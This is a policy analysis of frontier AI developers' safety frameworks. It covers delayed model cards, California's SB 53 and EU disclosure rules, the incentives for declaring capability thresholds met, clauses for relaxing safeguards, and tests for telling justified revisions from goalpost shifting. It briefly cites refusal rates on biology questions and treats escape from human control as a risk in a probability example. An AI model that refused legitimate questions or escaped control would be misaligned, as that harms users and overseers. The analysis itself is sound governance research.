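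Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, was concerned about other companies too, but he told TIME that his group had singled out Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Google was not the slowest to publish in 2025, and its short first card was no worse than some of its competitors' documents. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about equally brief.

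Google published its threshold results sooner for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5. In May 2025, it planned to release a detailed technical report only after the Gemini 2.5 models became generally available, and a longer report appeared in late June. It published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's safety framework tests in November 2025, the same month it released the model.

### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

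OpenAI justified the missing report by arguing that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. If that is correct, the Seoul commitments do not apply to GPT-4.1, because they cover only frontier AI. The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compares models from several companies, mostly using each company's own figures. GPT-4.1 scored below o3 on all six tests that have results for both. It was also behind the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available when OpenAI released GPT-4.1.

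| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5.4% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA diamond) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 41.6% | 49.4% | 52.9% |

OpenAI also determined that o3 was below its High level, so GPT-4.1, a weaker model, is unlikely to have reached that level. But the tests showing that GPT-4.1 is weaker measure general ability, and a model that is weaker overall can still match the best models at one dangerous task. Without a report, the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 was not such a model.

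The definition also creates a loophole because it is relative. A model that would have been at the frontier a year earlier can fall outside the commitments once its developer has built something better. The text does not specify whether "the most advanced models" include unreleased ones. If they do, a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use could claim that nothing it sells is frontier AI. OpenAI's defence therefore fits the commitments, but it would be a poor general rule for deciding which models need a report.

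### What changed when publication became law

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called this a "light-touch approach". Developers have to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not specify how safe a model must be. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

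The act, whose text is in California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, answers several of the questions that the Seoul commitments left open.

| Question | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What is a release? | No definition | Making the model available to others, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it |
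| When is a report due? | No deadline | Before the release or at the same time |
| What must a company disclose about outside testers? | How they are involved, "if at all" | How far they were involved, if the company is a large developer |
| Who can penalise a breach? | Nobody | California's attorney general |

OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would not work under this law, because any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power counts as a frontier model, even if better models exist. OpenAI would instead have to show that it trained GPT-4.1 with less than that amount. This test is clearer, but the public often cannot apply it because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

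Google's "experimental" argument would have a little more support under California law than in the Seoul text. Google was collecting feedback, so it could say that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly to evaluate it. But it would struggle to explain why an evaluation needed hundreds of millions of users, or why it had advertised the release as a way to get the model to more people. A release to a small group of partners, such as Gemini 4 Argon's, is harder to classify. If the partners are testing the model for Google, the report may not be due yet, but if they are using it for their own work, it probably is.

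The law also applies to some models before release. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the National Law Review. These summaries do not go to the public.

The law gives a developer longer to publish a material change to its safety framework, up to 30 days after making it. In principle, the developer could change a threshold and release a model under the new wording before publishing the revised framework. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

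The European Union's code of practice mainly covers what companies report to regulators. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, with limited room for delay. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore meet its obligations on time while the public still had no report. This is less useful to independent researchers, but it lets the AI Office receive details that would be dangerous to publish.

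New York's RAISE Act will add legal duties in a second American state from 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the releases in the table.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model with missing safeguards, which was the first prominent complaint under SB 53. Fortune reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored the law, also rejected OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework. OpenAI cited the system card in its defence. The critics may have been wrong, but they could make a specific accusation because the card showed how OpenAI had applied its own rule.

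Grok 4.5 is a more direct test of the duty to publish on time. Users of the coding tool Cursor got access to it on 8 July 2026, and xAI released it to the public the next day. The news site Forkast reported that the public release came with "no formal model card, no system card, and no safety benchmarks of any kind". xAI later published a model card, but wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to describe the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations.

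If Grok 4.5 is above the computing limit, xAI had to publish a transparency report by the time it released the model. The missing card does not prove that xAI broke the law, because the act does not require a document with that name and the required information could be elsewhere on the company's website. But a large developer has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, and Forkast found no safety results of any kind. That is enough to justify an inquiry by the attorney general.

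The attorney general appears to have taken no public enforcement action over a late or missing safety document by the end of November 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens and campaign groups cannot sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

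## What does a developer gain or lose by declaring a threshold met?

In spring 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, while Google and OpenAI declared that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, respectively, had not reached a biology threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's late change to its security standard, thought that those two models were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 bar and that they had much weaker safeguards. If he was right, Anthropic took on burdens that its competitors avoided, even though their models were equally worrying.

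### Similar scores, different labels

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which expert virologists average 22%, comes closest to a common measure. The scores below come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks test results. Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update, stands in for Opus 4.

| Model | VCT score | Developer's verdict on biology |
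|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | Below the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Below the CCL, and no CBRN alert |
| OpenAI o3 | 44% | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | ASL-3 as a precaution, like Opus 4 |

These scores support Greenblatt as far as a written test can, but he put the chance that o3 was above OpenAI's threshold at only about 35%. His comparison mostly means nobody had published a test that ruled out the danger for any of the three models.

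Opus 4 may still have been more dangerous in ways the VCT does not measure, such as help with planning, for which only Anthropic had published a human trial. The companies' reports do little to settle this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on the three models and found that each company presented the VCT differently. OpenAI used an easier version, with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which SecureBio recommended only after OpenAI's report had come out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report did not show.

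Google's report gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the human score for the VCT came from the harder version of that test. None of the three companies said what result would have overturned its conclusion.

The wording of the thresholds explains little of the difference. OpenAI used a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one, which if anything made OpenAI's threshold slightly easier to reach. The rules for doubtful cases matter more, because only Anthropic's required the stronger safeguards in such cases.

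Outsiders cannot observe how willing a company is to declare a threshold met, but the timing of declarations offers a hint. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their first biology declarations once their safeguards were ready, when declaring had fewer drawbacks. A company also writes its own rule for doubtful cases, so it can build a reluctance to declare into its framework years in advance. The public evidence suggests that these rules and the readiness of safeguards explain when companies declared better than any large difference between the models does.

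### What declaring costs

A declaration commits the developer to building and running safeguards. Anthropic called the extra computing for its classifiers "moderate", but the staff's work is harder for outsiders to see. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes what ASL-3 required. Staff had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. They also had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partners selling access to Claude used the same protections. Much of this fell to people with other priorities, some of whom disagreed about what was dangerous.

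The product also becomes less useful to some customers. When SecureBio ran its human pathology and molecular biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but a biologist whose questions are refused can switch to a model that answers them.

Declaring a higher threshold met would have been far more burdensome. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next level would have required protection against theft by state-backed programmes. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable determinations as a result. He had a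 reason to stress the pressure, because it supported the policy change he was defending, but the admission is also awkward for Anthropic, his employer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also conclude that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold met.

The public may also not take a declaration seriously. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A company that pauses in this zone bears the full burden of pausing and may seem to be raising a false alarm. A company that declares the threshold met without pausing may get alarming headlines, as OpenAI did when Fortune reported its precautionary declaration about ChatGPT agent as if it were a finding.

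### What declaring brings

Careful companies may attract customers, business partners and staff, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). They may also be ready sooner for new regulation, have more say in how governments write it, and suffer less damage to their reputation after an accident. Karnofsky found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard is practical, so it is much easier to require something companies already do. A developer that declares a threshold met early can therefore turn its own practice into a rule for its competitors.

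Declaring a threshold met also has an internal benefit. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a public commitment that obliged its departments to cooperate. He is less sure that this was the best use of their effort.

Publicity does not explain the pattern of declarations, though sceptics suspect it is the real motive because a model dangerous enough to need special protection also sounds impressive. It may explain the tone of some announcements, such as Sam Altman's about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company seeking attention would probably not have classified o3 as below High while warning that its models were close to reaching that level. Anthropic disclosed its AI research determination quietly, in an amended prospectus, although investors may well see faster research as good news.

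### An invented example with two developers

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, two developers, A and B, have equally capable models that have probably reached a threshold. Each can declare the threshold met and add safeguards, or stay silent. Declaring costs a developer $40 million in computing, staff and lost customers. Each declaration also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $30 million to each developer because a disaster would hurt the whole industry.

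If developers A and B both declare a threshold met, each pays $40 million and gets safety worth $60 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If only A declares, each gets safety worth $30 million, but only A pays the $40 million, so A loses $10 million and B gains $30 million.

| | B declares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A declares | A +$20m, B +$20m | A −$10m, B +$30m |
| A stays silent | A +$30m, B −$10m | A 0, B 0 |

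A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather be in the top left corner, where both declare, than the bottom right, where neither does. But each is $10 million better off staying silent, whatever the other does, so if each looks only at its own payoff, neither declares.

A shared test with a published cut-off would let others see when a developer had met the threshold but not declared it. If customers took $15 million of business away from any developer that scored above the cut-off without adding safeguards, a developer that stayed silent while the other declared would gain $15 million, compared with $20 million if it also declared. If the other stayed silent, it would lose less by declaring than by staying silent too. A shared test would also let each developer promise to declare if the other does, because each could check on the other.

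If an independent body judged both models and its verdict made safeguards mandatory, developers could no longer choose whether to declare a threshold met. Two similar models would get the same label, and both developers would prefer $20 million each to nothing. The nearest real case is METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, though METR had no power to impose safeguards. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met five days after METR published the assessment, but that doesn't prove the findings prompted the decision.

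A legal penalty deters a developer from staying silent if the expected fine is more than the $10 million gained by silence. If the authorities had a one in four chance of proving a breach, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small to do this unless the authorities could prove many violations.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry in 2026. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. In the example, such a company would be a developer B that values each declaration at only $10 million. B would lose $20 million if both developers declared, so it would refuse a mutual promise to declare. It would declare only if the expected penalty for not declaring exceeded $30 million.

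The example also leaves out trust and readiness, which may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both took precautions in biology in 2025. If a good reputation is worth more than $10 million, a developer gains by declaring even when its competitor stays silent. That is plausible when the precautions are classifiers the company has already built, but much less so when they include a pause of several years.

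### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor has none

Several developers reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a comparable model without them. Williams and colleagues found that six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with what else was available when judging its danger. The other three companies' frameworks had clauses about relaxing safeguards.

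| Developer | When it may relax | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 until February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the other developer's |
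| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security | None |

The argument for these clauses is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a developer that keeps its expensive safeguards loses customers without making anyone much safer.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer could establish this. The developer would have to know that the other model had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic could not determine even for its own Opus 4. It would also have to know that the other company's safeguards were weaker, although companies keep some of them secret. Attackers would have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together.

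The argument is weakest for harm that does not depend on an attacker's choice. If a second popular chatbot drops its protections, more people will get dangerous health advice. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Even if assessments are accurate, each company that lowers its standards could give the next a reason to do the same. Williams and colleagues warn that a single careless developer could set the standard for everyone, or that risk could rise in small steps. If six developers in turn each made a change that raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by 34%. OpenAI's clause offers some protection because it requires the company to keep its standards above those of the competitor it is responding to, but OpenAI can still lower its standards as that competitor's fall.

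A developer that uses such a clause may also face a legal risk. A company that once recognised a danger and guarded against it would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses before he joined Anthropic, and METR's 2023 proposal included one. METR said that a company using the clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Anthropic put its clause in a footnote, and many readers took the policy as unconditional. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others replied that a promise the company can change whenever it likes is not a commitment.

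Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did less. Since February 2026, it has started from weaker safeguards for future, more capable models, and it strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs. Williams and Freund prefer this to keeping the pause pledge and relying on the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

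Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes some protection against that temptation. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that competitors had not yet forced this choice on it but probably would.

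### Do laws that enforce a company's own framework reward vagueness?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to follow safety frameworks that they largely write themselves. The Midas Project argues that this rewards companies for promising little. A company that promises to weigh the evidence is almost impossible to catch breaking its word, unlike one that promises to stop at a precise test score. In the invented example, if vague wording cut the chance of proving a breach from one in four to one in 20, the fine needed to deter silence would rise from $40 million to $200 million.

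Anthropic is the Midas Project's main example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed RSP remained voluntary.

Anthropic's less suspicious explanation for using separate documents is that the law defines catastrophic risk differently and it wants to keep the RSP focused on the dangers it considers most important. The law also cannot have started the trend towards looser wording, because Anthropic replaced several exact testing rules with general ones in October 2024 and OpenAI dropped its fixed limit on remaining risk in April 2025, both before the law. The incentive is real, but its clearest effect so far is that Anthropic's most detailed promises are outside the document it wrote for the law.

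The Midas Project reports Dean Ball's view that the law's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. The group partly agrees, but does not want the companies to write the standards either. Audits would not be enough, since an auditor could only confirm that a company had followed an undemanding document. The group points instead to American accounting, where a federal regulator supervises an expert non-profit body that writes the rules. If such a body defined the danger thresholds, a developer could no longer lower its legal risk by describing its own thresholds more loosely.

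## How can a justified revision be told from goalpost shifting?

Developers write their own thresholds, so they can also rewrite them. A developer may recalibrate a threshold because better evidence shows that it tracked the danger badly, or shift the goalposts because a model is about to trigger it. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the new wording, since a company could adopt the same wording for either reason. They have to look at when and how the company made the change.

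### Reasons to change a threshold

Developers wrote their first thresholds before they had good tests or detailed threat models. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", partly because laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

Keeping a bad threshold can waste effort or leave a danger undetected. The example virology limit in xAI's first draft would have been too strict as a limit on underlying ability. Anthropic's old AI research threshold, by contrast, could have missed the kind of speed-up before full automation that METR warned about.

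The danger can also change while the model stays the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects thresholds to evolve because society adapts to AI systems. If every seller of synthetic DNA began screening its orders, for example, the same advice from a model would help fewer attackers, and a higher threshold might protect people just as well. Cheaper laboratory equipment would be a reason to lower the threshold.

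### Reasons for suspicion

A developer profits from a looser threshold and holds most of the evidence about whether the change is right. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, as the Midas Project recalls, that companies would easily discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

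A framework can become looser even if every revision is honest. Suppose a developer has ten thresholds, of which five are too strict and five too lax. If it reviews all ten, it will loosen five and tighten five. But if it reviews a threshold only when a model is about to trigger it, it will mostly review the strict ones, because models reach those first. It will then loosen five thresholds, each for a good reason, and leave the five lax ones unchanged.

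### How much the frameworks have weakened

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Other members of the team then reviewed the scores.

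| Framework | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
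| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last row shows that a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already promised. But the scores measure only whether companies put promises in writing, not whether the promises were good or the companies kept them. A company could score well for a clear threshold even if it was set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

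Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Google DeepMind changed its statement that it "will" update its safety cases to say that it "may". It also replaced the names of three councils that oversee the framework with "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues object that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't distinguish adaptation from weakening. They don't accuse either company of bad faith, since a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does internally.

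In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions, commitment by commitment, to measure how well companies had explained such changes. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place. That figure overstates the decline because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, weakening accounts for just under half of all changes.

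Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation from the company. In those eight, the companies did not mention 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only in general terms. Microsoft, for instance, said it was "adjusting" how often it would discuss improvements to its framework, when it had moved from every six months to every twelve. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings (33% against 30%), but were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely, naming the subject without saying that the promise had become weaker.

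These figures are less certain than they look. Claude models did much of the classification, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. No other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The models' classifications also conflicted fairly often on whether a company had clearly announced a change.

A developer can explain a revision at length and still leave out some of the changes. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as an example of a weakening with extensive public reasoning. By Zhu's count, that explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but left out 27 of 86 changes. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

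### Six tests for a revision

| Question | Points to recalibration | Points to goalpost shifting | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change come before the developer knew the model's results? | Before | After | Stelling and colleagues warn about changes near major releases; the question about results is new |
| What reason did the developer give? | New evidence about the danger | Competitors, cost or no reason | Stelling and colleagues want reasons; separating danger from competitors is new |
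| Do its revisions ever tighten anything? | Some do | All loosen | Zhu measures this |
| Did it publish the old and new texts together? | Yes, with every change marked | Only the new text | Zhu |
| Did an outsider review the change? | Yes, with access to the evidence | No | Stelling and colleagues score outside audits; applying this to revisions is new |
| Does it still report the verdict under the old threshold? | Yes, at least for the next model | No | New |

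None of these tests is decisive alone. Meta revised its framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. Previously, Meta had committed not to release a model that reached its high threshold. The revision allows Meta to release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This change applied to Muse Spark, which Meta judged to be high risk without safeguards. Meta almost certainly had test results for the model when it revised the framework.

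Meta stated in its list of changes that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce the risk of such models to moderate, so that text may have allowed the same release. Meta does badly on timing but well on disclosure, and judging it on only one would be misleading.

A developer can change a framework without giving it a new version number, which is one reason to compare the old and new texts. In March 2025, according to Zhu, Meta replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

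Competitors' actions can be a good reason to change a promised response, but such a change is not a recalibration. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards, that may affect how much good a pause would do, but the developer's own model is still just as able to help someone build a weapon. A company that changes its policy for this reason should therefore say that it is now accepting a risk it had promised to avoid.

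The most informative step would be for the developer to keep reporting whether its models cross the old threshold. This would often take little extra work, because the developer could apply both definitions to the same test results. If the next model were below both thresholds, outsiders would know that the change had not affected its release. If the model were above the old threshold but below the new one, the developer would have to defend the difference in public. Reporting the old result would be harder if it depended on tests the developer had abandoned, but the developer could run them one last time.

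### The tests applied to five changes

| | ASL-3 insider footnote, May 2025 | Removal of persuasion, April 2025 | Google's CCLs, September 2025 | AI research threshold, February 2026 | End of the pause pledge, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results? | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged for o3 | After Deep Think's alert; cannot be judged for Gemini 3 Pro | No, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 verdict | Before any publicly known need to pause |
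| Reason | Theft matters little to the main risks; no new evidence | Outside the new definition of severe harm; no new evidence | Closer to real-world harm; no evidence published | Thresholds had proved ambiguous | Ambiguous evidence, competitors and politics |
| Anything tightened? | No | Yes, the High level for cyber | Yes, a new CCL for manipulation | Yes, from July expected progress also counts | Yes, regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
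| Old and new texts together? | Yes, marked up | No, a list of changes | No, an announcement | No, an announcement | No, an announcement |
| Outside review of the change? | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Old verdict still reported? | No | No | No | Only for Opus 4.6, before the change | Cannot be judged |

The insider footnote appeared eight days before the launch of Opus 4, which looks suspicious but proves little. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying when it concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and whether its security met the old standard on that date.

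OpenAI narrowed the purpose of its framework when it removed persuasion. The change doesn't look like goalpost shifting, because OpenAI had rated every earlier model Medium for persuasion and no model was known to be close to High. It wasn't a recalibration either, since OpenAI cited no new evidence that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI lists criteria for including a risk but doesn't explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

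Google's changes are the hardest to distinguish from goalpost shifting. It reworded its CBRN threshold seven weeks after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert. It could have removed most of the doubt by reporting whether the model also fell below the threshold as worded in February. In the same revision, Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but it made its AI research threshold harder to check by deleting the example of a doubling ("e.g. 2x").

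Of the five revisions, Anthropic's change to its AI research threshold had the worst timing, but later events support it best. The change came two weeks after Anthropic acknowledged that the old threshold was becoming very hard to rule out. Nine months later, Anthropic declared the new threshold met, so the revision had not put it out of reach. This is good evidence against goalpost shifting, but it is weaker than it seems. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in the same rewrite, so declaring the threshold met in November had much milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy.

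When Anthropic ended its pause pledge, it argued that some of the safeguards its higher levels called for might be impossible for one developer to achieve. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". This was not a recalibration, and Anthropic didn't present it mainly as one. The company wrote that it could have defined the higher levels in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Its decision not to do so counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice than an openly abandoned promise.

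Anthropic had been less open about an earlier step. In October 2024, it replaced part of its original promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation. The policy still required a pause in training in some cases until February 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have required one when Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met that November.

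### What the law requires when a framework changes

A company can loosen its framework under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, but according to Zhu, they require it to disclose and explain the change.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Large developers | Companies that sign the code |
| What triggers the duty? | A "material modification", which the law doesn't define | Any update; companies must also assess the framework at least every 12 months |
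| What must the company provide? | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a changelog stating how and why it changed |
| Who receives it, and when? | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |

These duties help reveal a company's reasons for a revision, but the company can meet them with a general statement that leaves out individual changes. Companies left 60% of changes unclear or unmentioned in the three revisions Zhu studied from before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five from after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

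The AI Office receives each version and can compare them, but the public can do so only if old versions stay available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the California law, lists the changes across four versions, but Zhu could not find the first three on the company's website, so readers have no way to check the list.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy with all edits marked, would satisfy the first part. Anthropic published one for its April 2026 revision, which had edits in 15 places. Nine of these produced five material changes, and the rest were editorial. Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly explain two of the five, so a reader without the redline could have missed them. Zhu's proposal would not require outside review or a verdict under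 the old threshold, so it would make changes visible without showing whether they were justified.

xAI may already have failed to meet the existing duty. Zhu found no explanation for any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026 that removed its last numerical conditions for release. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, and xAI had written the previous version to comply with it. Unless xAI published a justification that Zhu missed, it appears to have broken the 30-day rule.
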